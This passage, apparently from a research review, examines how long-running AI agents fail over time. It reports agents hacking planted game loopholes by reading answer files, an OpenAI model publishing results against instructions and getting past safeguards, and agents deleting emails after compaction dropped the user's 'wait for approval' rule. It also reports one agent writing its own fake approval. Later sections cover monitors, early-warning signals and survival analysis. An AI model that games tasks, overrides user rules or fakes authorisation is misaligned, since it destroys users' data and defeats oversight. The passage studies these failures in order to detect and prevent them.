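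The call for consistency led to few unsafe choices on its own. After three safe decisions, every model chose unsafe steps in at most 8% of scenarios. With the same call, GPT-5.5 chose unsafe steps in at most 3% of scenarios after one harmful decision and 76% after two, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 44% to 98%. Past misconduct can therefore make unsafe choices much more likely when something else in the context favours continuity. These were single choices based on short, hand-written logs, with the models' reasoning switched off where possible, so the percentages don't carry over directly to long runs.

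Memory can also carry misconduct from one task to the next. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of games with planted loopholes that software can monitor. In one experiment, agents played ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and remembered all of them. A file elsewhere on the system contained the answer, and reading it counted as a hack.

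GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 of these ten-game runs. They often played several games before their first hack, but after that they almost always hacked again. Two other models never hacked in this set-up. A test of only one game would have missed many of the runs in which a model later hacked.

Roth and colleagues call hacking addictive, but a high rate of repetition could also occur if some runs were prone to hacking from the start. If half of all runs hacked in 90% of their games and the other half never did, the hacking rate after a first hack would be 90%, compared with 45% overall, even though no run had changed. The late first hacks are evidence against this explanation, because a run with a 90% chance of hacking in each game would get through three games without hacking only one time in a thousand.

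Something probably changes within the runs, but it may be only the agent's knowledge, since an agent that has found the answer file knows where to look next time. A tester could separate knowledge from a growing willingness to cheat by telling the agent where the file is before the first game. If hacking then began at once, the earlier delay was mostly the time it took to find the file. If hacking still began late, the experience of playing, losing or cheating would be the more likely cause.

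### OpenAI's long-running model

The model that posted its results publicly against instructions was in limited, monitored use inside OpenAI at the time. The company discovered this and other failures that its pre-release tests had missed. Earlier models gave up at obstacles, so their runs were in effect censored, ending before such failures could appear. The absence of failures in those runs was therefore poor evidence about a model that kept trying.

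OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long rollouts (complete runs of a task), and it trained the model to remember them. The model then stayed aligned through longer rollouts. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, rather than each action separately, and can pause the session for the user to inspect.

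OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access and in July 2026 reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since.

The account gives neither failure rates nor hours of use, so an outsider can't work out how much lower the hazard now is. OpenAI also changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls at the same time, so we can't tell from the weeks without incident after access resumed how much each change contributed. The improvement on long rollouts does suggest that forgotten instructions were part of the problem.

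### Drift, accumulated risk and late situations

An agent can fail late in a run without having drifted. Suppose 2% of 20-step runs contain a violation, compared with 18% of 200-step runs. A constant risk of 0.1% per step would produce both figures, since 1 − 0.999^20 is 2.0% and 1 − 0.999^200 is 18.1%. The agent could therefore be as reliable at step 200 as at step 1. Alternatively, the extra violations might come from a situation that short runs never reach, such as a final clean-up of files.

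| Explanation | Risk per step, among runs with no failure so far | Failure rate when the same situation comes early or late |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Rises | Higher when it comes late |
| Constant risk that accumulates | Stays level | The same |
| Situations that arise only late | Rises when they arrive | The same |

Measuring the risk at each step requires a record of when each failure happened. Success rates on tasks of different lengths are not enough, as Zhao (2026) proves for widely used models of such rates in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Hidden differences between runs can make the average risk fall, so individual runs may drift even when the average stays level. A more direct test is to present the agent with the same situation early and late in a run.

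*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows why both kinds of measurement are necessary. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records one at a time and had to flag any code it had already seen. Its risk of a first error in flagging repeats was about six times as high after step 200 as before. The increase came from harder cases that arose only late, rather than from drift. Some repeated codes had first appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and gaps that long can't occur near the start. For gaps of 5 or 40 steps, which occurred throughout, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it.

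The model wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 of 3,740 after it. A new code is the same kind of case at any point, so this rise in false alarms looks more like a real decline in accuracy. However, the model also had more old codes to confuse with new ones by then, and the experiment can't separate that from the effects of time or a longer context.

If an agent does fail more often in the same situation late in a run, a tester can edit the context to help find out why. The tester can replace the agent's past actions with correct ones of equal length, as Sinha and colleagues did, or keep the history and repeat the instructions, as Shen and colleagues did in their email experiment. Their agents resumed the same kind of task after the short and the long exchange, so more opportunities or a new situation can't explain the extra violations after the long one. Restating the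 rule removed the increase, which suggests that the rule had lost its influence on the agent.

Several explanations can apply to one run. In Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens, every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, these collapses had no clear link to the context window filling up. The first bad step may come by chance, at a roughly constant risk, and the agent may then continue the pattern. Serval saw this persistence on a small scale. After one number in a running count was deliberately changed, the model continued from the wrong value in all 20 runs, but a repeated reminder of the true value corrected it within two steps.

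Controlled tests of this kind are scarce for runs that last days. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses two proposals for keeping an agent to its objective, dividing long goals into smaller ones and having the agent periodically review its course, but it found no benchmark that measures whether either works over hours or days. In the simulated towns, Akkil and colleagues saw populations with identical roles and rules but different models diverge within the first week. Some ended in stable government, while another died out. The researchers ran each town only once, which is not enough to estimate how the risk changes from day to day. A design needing less computation would save an agent's full state on day 3 and again on day 9, then give many copies of each the same provocation. If the day-9 copies broke the rules more often, something in the six days between had made the agent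 less safe.

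## Rules lost when an agent's history is summarised

A long-running agent can drift from a rule that is still in its context, or it can lose the rule altogether. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task can produce far more than that. Most agent software handles this by compaction, which replaces the agent's earlier history with a short summary.

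Compaction begins when the number of tokens in the context reaches a set threshold, usually 90–95% of the window. The software pauses the task and asks a model, normally the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far. It then discards the old history and puts the summary into a fresh context, from which the agent resumes the task.

Systems differ in what they put into the fresh context besides the summary. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work with compaction, keeps the original task prompt and the agent's latest step. In Salle and colleagues' coding experiments, the agent kept only the summary and the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions. A rule in the user's first message therefore lasted only if every summary repeated it.

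### Why a summary leaves out a rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails and ignored messages to stop, so Yue ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down. Yue wrote in a post, reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026), that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction of the agent's history, which lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives the same cause, citing Yue. The tests on the small inbox ended before the first compaction, so they gave no evidence of whether the instruction would survive one.

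*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created the incident with a different model and 460 emails. In 20 runs, the agent deleted nothing before its context reached 100,000 tokens and the software summarised it. The team then continued each run five times with a short message, such as "Continue", that did not authorise deletion. The agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. It did so in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept the rule, and in 28 of the 75 where it had not.

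A summary is meant to let the agent continue its task, and the agent can often do that without knowing the user's rules. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 prompts that agent software uses to request summaries, and finds that most ask for decisions and next steps, which don't include rules such as "wait for my approval". The user may also have stated a rule only once, long before the summary, and a summary without it still reads as complete. Summaries have little room for rules, too. Those in tests by Wang and colleagues reduced 100,000 tokens to a few hundred. Rules can be lost even when the prompt asks for them. Salle and colleagues used a prompt that requested lasting constraints, but the first summary still left out about one of the task's three rules on average.

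### How often rules go missing

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone, about six times the rate. Instructions of these last two kinds are also harder to recover, because an instruction such as pausing for review may exist only in the conversation, while an agent can often recover a specification from the code it has already written.

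The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives a much worse result. They inserted a user's rule, such as a ban on sending emails without showing a draft, at the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the rules. Two methods that don't write summaries kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. Of 126 rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

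Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues mostly tested open models and built many of their histories by joining separate conversations, whereas Salle and colleagues examined sessions from people using a commercial coding agent. Operators can't safely rely on the loss rate from either study, so they need to measure the rate for their own summariser and kind of work.

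### What agents do without the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents violate a rule after losing it. Seven models each received a rule, worked through routine steps, and were then asked to do something the rule prohibited, such as sending an email outside the company. The main experiment had 1,323 episodes, covering nine rules and several conditions. No model broke its rule while the rule was in view. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule took the prohibited action 47% of the time, so one compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

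For five of the models, a judge model checked whether the rule was still in the compacted context. The violation rate was 0% in the 90 episodes where the rule remained and 38% in the 315 where it was missing. These episodes include some in which Chen deliberately made the rule more likely to disappear.

Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Trained norms are stored in the model's weights, which compaction doesn't change. A safety test that covers only trained norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

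Chen's summaries were also deliberately short, which makes the 30% figure higher than it would be with longer summaries. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%.

An agent that has lost a rule can do worse than Chen's 38% if a tempting shortcut is available. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested five models on four simulated workplace tasks and counted a "loss of control" whenever an agent took an unauthorised action that had a real effect in the simulation. The rate was 0% with either the full history or a summary that kept the rules, but 87% with a summary that left them out. In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare to restore an earlier version of some software and then wait for approval. In all 25 runs without the approval rule, the agent went ahead without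 waiting.

Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the rules and chose tasks with high failure rates, so 87% measures the harm once a rule is gone. An operator estimating the risk from ordinary compaction would have to multiply a similar figure by the chance that the summary loses the rule.

### The summariser and the agent

Using the organisation-specific rules, Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the violation rate for each pair over 15 episodes.

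| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM did well in the main experiment because its summaries tend to keep the rule. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule more than half the time. The summariser had a larger effect than the agent. GLM's summaries brought every agent's violation rate down to 13% or less, while the rates with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93%. That range suggests the agent matters too, so Chen goes slightly too far in concluding that the failure lies in the summariser and not in the agent. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for writing summaries has changed the configuration and should renew the safety claim, even if the agent still runs on the same model.

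### Deleted or ignored

Gamage found that agents increasingly broke a formatting ban as a conversation grew, even though the ban was still in the context. Gamage attributes this to diluted attention, where the model gives the rule less weight as more text accumulates. This is a hypothesis, because the companies that serve these models don't expose the attention weights. Chen instead attributes violations after compaction to the rule being deleted.

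The two explanations imply opposite effects of compaction. Because compaction shortens the context, it should make agents more obedient if length is the problem. Chen tested this with GLM. The model never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, but broke it 60% of the time with a summary that omitted the rule. Restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to 0%. Ying and colleagues likewise found no violations when they used faithful summaries.

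Chen's test covered one model and a fairly short context, whereas Gamage's conversations reached about 35,000 tokens. In the inbox experiment, the agent obeyed the rule until its context reached 100,000 tokens, and it began deleting emails only after compaction shortened that context.

Some failures happen even when compaction hasn't removed the rule. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one case, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. Agents probably break both rules they have lost and rules still in their context, depending on the model and the rule. An operator can tell these failures apart by saving the context at the time of a violation and searching it for the rule. If the rule is missing, compaction is the likely cause, but if it is there,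 the cause must be something else, such as the length of the context.

### Counting compactions

If a rule survives each compaction with probability 0.9, it survives ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Its half-life is between six and seven compactions. An agent that loses the rule doesn't always break it. If it does so on 38% of prohibited requests, the chance of a violation at the first such request after ten compactions is about 0.65 × 0.38, or 25%.

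The risk of losing a rule is better measured per compaction than per hour, because an agent that reads long files may compact its history several times in an hour. The number of compactions also depends on the operator's settings. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about twice with a threshold of 380,000. If a rule had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have a 21% chance of lasting through a run at the lower threshold and an 81% chance at the higher one. GPT-5.4's task scores hardly differed between thresholds, so a developer who watched only the scores would not notice rules disappearing.

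Compaction is more likely to lose a rule when the history is longer, so compacting less often isn't necessarily safer. The table uses results from Wang and colleagues for their best open summariser on one set of agent histories. The last column assumes that every compaction is equally likely to keep the rule.

| Tokens before each compaction | Chance that one compaction keeps the rule | Compactions per 100,000 tokens | Chance that the rule survives them all |
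|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 90% | 10 | 35% |
| 50,000 | 59% | 2 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 36% | 1 | 36% |

Here, compacting less often has almost no advantage. The number of compactions is therefore a good measure of how long a rule lasts as long as the threshold stays the same, but the total number of tokens compacted may be better for comparing different thresholds. The last column is a calculation, because Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions.

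The share of rules that survives each compaction may also not be constant. Salle and colleagues found that summaries were missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. If every compaction had lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first, about 2.9 would have been missing by the tenth. Hidden differences between runs could explain the slowdown. Models did differ, with an average of 0.51 rules missing from Claude Opus 4.6's summaries and 2.73 from GPT-5.3-Codex's. An operator who measures only the first compaction could therefore overestimate later losses.

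### Keeping rules outside the summary

The most direct remedy is to store the rules separately and copy them word for word into the context after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. In the main experiment, it reduced violations to 0% in all seven models, and in a separate test, agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. A pinned rule uses about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning 15 irrelevant rules alongside the important one caused no violations.

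An operator can get the same protection by putting the rule in the system message, if the software preserves that message during compaction. Users who add a rule halfway through a task usually can't put it there. After the email deletions, OpenClaw saved Yue's rule to a memory file, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The file helps only if the software reloads it after each compaction. When Chen placed a rule in a memory entry that was part of the compacted history, violations rose by 45 percentage points.

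Pinning also requires someone to identify the rule first. Wang and colleagues automated this step with a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting rule to a register, which the software attaches to every summary. The register captured 90–95% of the rules, while ordinary summaries kept 1–12%. It was least reliable for rules about actions, such as asking before sending an email, missing about 12% of them. It can't capture unstated rules. Because the register only gains entries, it may also keep a rule that the user has since withdrawn.

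An agent may still break a pinned rule if the rest of the summary contradicts it. In one inbox run, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. Restating the rule then gives the agent two conflicting instructions. The method in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* therefore removes summary entries that the original history doesn't support.

A pinned rule can still lose influence as the context grows again. Gamage recommends restating rules at intervals, at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3. Compliance with the formatting ban fell to half at roughly that point, so a safety rule would need a much shorter interval. For irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, it is safer for the software to block the action until the user approves it, because this works whether or not the rule is still in the agent's context.

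## Signs that come before the behaviour changes

Many of the failures described so far followed a long stretch of good test results. If something inside the system was already changing, a developer who measured it could act before the failure happened. Researchers have proposed several internal warning signs, mostly from experiments on small networks.

A signal is useful only if it comes early enough to act on and rarely fires when no failure is coming. The time between the signal and the change in behaviour is its lead time. The developer also has to set the threshold in advance, because anyone who already knows when a run failed can find some measurement that crossed some line shortly before.

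### Why most alarms can be false

When failures are rare, even an accurate signal gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of weeks precede a failure, and a signal fires in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of quiet ones. Over 10,000 weeks, the average result would be:

| | Weeks | Signal fires | Signal stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure follows | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| No failure follows | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

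Of the signal's 585 alarms, 90 (about 15%) are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the signal could fire in at most about 0.9% of quiet weeks.

An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be useful, because a failure is 15 times as likely after it as in an average week. The alarm would justify rerunning some tests, but probably not withdrawing a product. The team also has to keep responding to alarms after some turn out to be false. If weeks are independent, there is a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without failures.

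### Progress measures in a network that adds

The clearest example of a hidden change during a plateau comes from modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds on a clock with 113 hours. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 hours is a turn of 270° and 5 hours is a turn of 150°, which add up to 420°. That points the same way as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this on several circles at once. The numbers wrap round each circle a different number of times, called the circle's frequency. The finished network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

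Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to build two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before behaviour changes abruptly. Both start with a standard calculation that splits the network's scores for the possible answers into waves of different frequencies.

- Restricted loss is the network's error when only the waves at the five key frequencies remain. It falls as the general rule becomes good enough to work alone.
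- Excluded loss is the error on the training sums after removing those waves. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the rule.

| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

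For 8,000 epochs, the network moved from memorised answers to the rule while its training and test losses stayed flat. Test performance did not jump until the last phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

Nobody could have used these measures as a warning during that run, because nobody knew the five frequencies until training was over. The measures don't carry over to other runs either. When Prakash and Martin trained a similar network on the same task, its main frequencies were 6, 16 and 49, none of which is among the first network's five. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that progress measures typically come from analysing the finished mechanism and then looking back at earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the change will happen.

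### From a known mechanism to a forecast

A progress measure can give warning if the same mechanism forms in every run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this with induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage by copying what came next the first time. Before a transformer can do this, it develops a previous-token head, a component that attends to the token just before the current one.

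Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm that fired when the previous-token head reached a set strength gave 825 to 1,125 steps of warning, with a median of 975. An alarm based on the training loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when induction appeared, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change already under way. A signal can therefore correlate closely with the time of a change without giving much warning of it.

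Howe then settled on the rule that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, before testing it on new runs. The rule was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 networks that could not learn induction because their text contained no repetition or they had too few layers. The alarm fired in none of them. This is encouraging, but an alarm that fires in 10% of such runs would also produce no false alarms in 15 runs about one time in five.

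The alarm failed in a language that Howe designed to defeat it, firing in all ten networks that could not learn induction. In that language, the previous token helped to predict the next one even without repetition, so the head formed for a different reason. Requiring an early rise in copying behaviour at the same time removed all ten false alarms, and the median lead in that language was 1,900 steps.

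A warning of reward hacking based on the early skills that Beigi and colleagues describe could have the same problem. One of those skills is judging whether an answer is correct, which a model would also need to check its own work honestly.

The lead time also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between alarm and induction about 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule worked better than a fixed lead time. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the change, so an alarm at step 5,000 would predict a change at about step 5,900.

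To build a similar alarm for a safety failure, a developer would need to know which component must form before the failure. They would also need comparison runs in which the failure can't happen, including some where that component forms for harmless reasons.

### Signals that don't require knowing the mechanism

Other researchers have looked for general signs that a network is about to change. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures whether the order of training updates matters. Starting from the same weights, one copy of the network trains on batch A and then batch B, while another trains on B and then A. The commutator defect is the distance between the two results, scaled by the sizes of the updates:

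D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches. The defect is zero if the loss surface has no curvature. Xu's alarm fires when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting value. On one task, the alarm came before grokking in 11 of 12 runs, and the other run had no detectable alarm. On another task, it came before grokking in all 15 runs. A different signal, based on how strongly the weights' movement is concentrated in one direction, came before grokking on two tasks but after it on a third.

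In the slowest runs, the lead between the alarm and grokking was 90–97% of the total time. An alarm that early is little help in predicting when the change will happen. Xu's formula for the first task, lead = 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the grokking step, also fails for slow runs. For a run that groks at step 115,000, about the slowest Xu observed, it gives a lead of roughly 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training started.

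A warning sign can also come early because it appears in every run, whether or not the behaviour later changes. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) attached a simple clustering model to a network's internal states and tracked when a single cluster stopped being a stable description of them. In modular addition, this happened at about step 37, and grokking followed at about step 8,900. But it happened just as early in the three runs without weight decay, none of which had grokked by step 50,000. The signal seems to mark when grokking becomes possible, while weight decay largely determines how long it then takes. Reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 delayed grokking from about step 8,900 to about step 147,000.

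Yang also tried the signal on image networks. In two runs with altered training settings, the signal departed from its normal course about eight epochs before accuracy did. One run ended with 25% accuracy and the other with 70%, compared with 55% for the normal run, so the signal's departure preceded a worse result in one case and a better result in the other. Yang chose the thresholds afterwards and ran each setting once.

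A change in the training recipe can make a reliable warning signal useless. Howe built a forecaster for grokking in digit networks from several measurements, including the weight norm. It gave 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms. But when Howe tested it on runs with an artificially controlled norm, neither it nor a simpler forecaster based on the norm alone still gave advance warning. A developer who changes the recipe needs to retest the alarm as well as the model.

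### Spectral signals of a collapse

Most of these signals precede a gain in ability. Anti-grokking, the late loss of accuracy in a network that had already generalised, is closer to a safety failure, and Prakash and Martin looked for signs of it. Their two signals need only the network's weights, so someone without the training or test data could use them.

The first sign comes from the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N for each layer, where W is the layer's weight matrix and N is the number of rows in W. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the layer amplifies inputs along its main directions. In a trained layer, the density of large eigenvalues λ tends to fall off as λ^−α. A smaller α means that a few directions dominate. According to the theory behind this measure, networks generalise best when α is about 2, and a value below 2 indicates overfitting.

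For the second signal, Prakash and Martin randomly shuffle all the weights in a layer. Shuffling destroys any pattern among the weights, so the eigenvalues should stay within the range that random matrix theory predicts. They call an eigenvalue far outside this range a correlation trap. A single extreme weight, such as the −14.8 in the collapsed digit network, can cause one.

| Measurement | Before generalising | Peak accuracy | Late in training |
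|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no weight decay: average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Digits, no weight decay: traps in first and second layers | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 7.5, 1 |
| Digits, with weight decay: traps in first and second layers | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Modular addition: average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Modular addition: average traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

Both signals seem to coincide with the collapse rather than precede it. In the digit network, α fell below 2 just after test accuracy had dropped significantly. The traps appeared at the onset of the collapse. Prakash and Martin show one layer with a single trap "right before collapse", but they don't report a lead time or a false-alarm rate.

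The exponent is also hard to interpret on its own. In the digit network, it fell both when accuracy was improving and when accuracy was collapsing. In modular addition, it rose again during the collapse to nearly its value before grokking, so an alarm set for an average below 2 would have missed the failure. Traps were more consistent, but they also appeared in the digit network with weight decay, which kept most of its accuracy, so an alarm set for the first trap would have greatly overstated the danger there.

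### Gradient peaks and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, is a test case closer to real safety concerns. The overlap score can identify a damaged model after fine-tuning, but a signal during fine-tuning would let the developer stop in time.

One possible early sign is a peak in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the current examples push on the weights. Turner and colleagues reported such a peak, along with a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, near the point where a model became misaligned. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) found that behaviour changed later in training than this peak. To track behaviour, Arnold and Lörch had a judge model score properties described in plain English, such as how aligned an answer is, as training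 proceeded. They call these properties order parameters, a term from physics for quantities that distinguish two phases of a material.

This delay would make the peak a useful warning if it appeared reliably before misalignment and not during harmless fine-tuning. It did not appear reliably when Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saw no clear peak in the gradient norm except one at about step 200, which they considered spurious.

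They also measured how sharply the path of the weights turned. With v(t) as the weights at step t, they calculated the cosine of the angle between v(t+5) − v(t) and v(t−5) − v(t). The cosine is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they double back. It spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the change in misalignment. In later phases it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

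Even the behavioural change can be misleading. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and further risky training hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky training made the model misaligned again. Their results come mainly from one model and one kind of advice, so a gradient peak may still give warning with other models or other kinds of advice. A developer would have to test this on both harmful and harmless data before relying on it.

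### Critical slowing down

Other sciences have a general theory of early warning, called critical slowing down. Imagine a ball in a dip that is gradually becoming shallower. After each small push, the ball takes longer to return to the bottom, and it wanders further away between pushes. In the simplest model, the ball's position x follows

dx/dt = −kx + noise

where k is the strength of the pull back to the bottom. The recovery time is proportional to 1/k, and so is the variance of x. If k falls from 1 to 0.25, both become four times as large. The autocorrelation, here the correlation between readings one time unit apart, rises from 0.37 to 0.78. At the tipping point k reaches zero, and the ball no longer returns.

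Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, lists applications to ecosystems, climate, epidemics and mental disorders, but describes the usual warning signals as having limited ability to predict a tipping point. One problem is that variance rises not only near a tipping point but also when the noise gets stronger. Masuda's method therefore raises an alarm only if the variance accelerates as theory predicts, rather than rising in a straight line. In a standard simulated system, it detected the approaching tipping point in all 100 runs, but its estimates of the tipping point's location were only moderately accurate, and the earliest alarms placed it much too close.

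*Echoes Before Collapse* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) compared simulated systems approaching a tipping point with stable systems in which only the noise had temporarily increased. In most cases, variance distinguished the two little better than chance. A neural network did better when trained to recognise flickering, in which a system switches briefly to another state and back before changing for good. On real data, the network detected flickering in three of five records, including one of an ancient shift to a drier climate in Ethiopia. It missed flickering in the other two, which were of dormice entering hibernation.

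To look for critical slowing down in a language model, a tester would need a graded measurement, such as the probability the model assigns to a refusal. A series of passed tests has no variance, however close the model is to failing. For an agent, the tester could insert the same small error into its history at intervals and count the steps it takes to recover. If recovery took longer each time, the agent would be losing stability. A harder workload could also slow recovery, so the tester would have to keep the surrounding task the same.

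These signs give no warning if the dip isn't changing. For the ball in the steadily shaken tray, k, the variance and the recovery time stay the same until the ball escapes. Masuda also notes that noise can push a system out before it reaches its tipping point, which shortens the warning even when the dip is getting shallower. Flickering might reveal that escapes are possible, but only if the system can come back, which it can't if the first escape permanently deletes something.

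## Estimating the time to failure from observed runs

When failures happen by chance, no signal precedes them, but a tester can still estimate how long runs usually last by observing many of them. The tester first defines the failure and chooses a unit of time, for example the first unapproved deletion and hours of running. For each run, the tester then records when the first failure happened or, if there was none, when the run stopped. These times give an estimate of the survival curve, and its shape shows roughly whether the hazard is rising, falling or level. Any forecast beyond the longest run needs a further assumption about the hazard, which the tester should state with the forecast.

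### A survival curve from ten runs

Most of the methods come from medicine. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) write in *Survival Analysis Part I* that cancer studies need them because some patients have not had the event being studied when follow-up ends, and because the recorded times are usually lopsided, with many early events and few late ones. One of the most common tools is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses every run, including those that never failed.

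Suppose a tester starts ten runs of an agent. Two fail, at hours 20 and 35. At hour 40 the tester stops two others because another team needs the machines. One more fails at hour 60, and the remaining five reach hour 100 without failing. For each failure, the tester calculates the share of runs still going just before it that continued past it, then multiplies these shares together.

| Hour | Event | Runs going just before | Share that got through | Estimated survival |
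|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One failure | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 35 | One failure | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 40 | Two runs stopped | 8 | – | 0.80 |
| 60 | One failure | 6 | 5/6 | 0.67 |
| 100 | Test ends | 5 | – | 0.67 |

The two stopped runs count among the runs at risk until hour 40 and then drop out. Treating them as successes would give an estimated survival of 0.70 at hour 100, and leaving them out would give 0.63. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* explains that the failure times set the intervals, so the curve steps down only when a run fails. The same method works for training runs in which reward hacking has not begun by the last step. If no run had failed, the curve would stay at 1 and the tester would need a different method.

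The estimate assumes that the stopped runs were no closer to failing than the others. That is reasonable if another team needed the machines, but not if an operator stopped the runs because they looked suspicious. If both stopped runs were about to fail at hour 40, the true figure at hour 100 would be 0.50, and if both would have lasted to the end, it would be 0.70. A monitor that pauses risky sessions, like the one OpenAI added for its long-running model, creates this problem. The tester then has to count pauses as a separate type of event or let some of the paused runs continue in a sandbox.

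Ten runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. Greenwood's formula, the standard way to put error bars on a Kaplan–Meier curve, gives a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.98 for the probability of lasting 100 hours without failure. The median time to failure can't be estimated, because fewer than half of the runs failed. A useful substitute is the restricted mean survival time, the average failure-free time up to a chosen limit. It equals the area under the curve up to that limit. With a limit of 100 hours, it is about 80 hours here.

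### How far the curve can be extended

The tester can estimate the hazard in each period by dividing the number of failures by the total hours of running in that period. Across all runs, there were two failures in 435 hours of running during the first 50 hours of each run, or 0.46% an hour. During the next 50 hours of each run, there was one failure in 260 hours of running, or 0.38% an hour. The hazard looks level, but with only three failures it could easily be rising or falling.

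A common way to allow for all three possibilities is the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls with time if k is below 1, and rises with time if k is above 1. The table shows three Weibull curves that pass through the estimated survival of 0.67 at hour 100.

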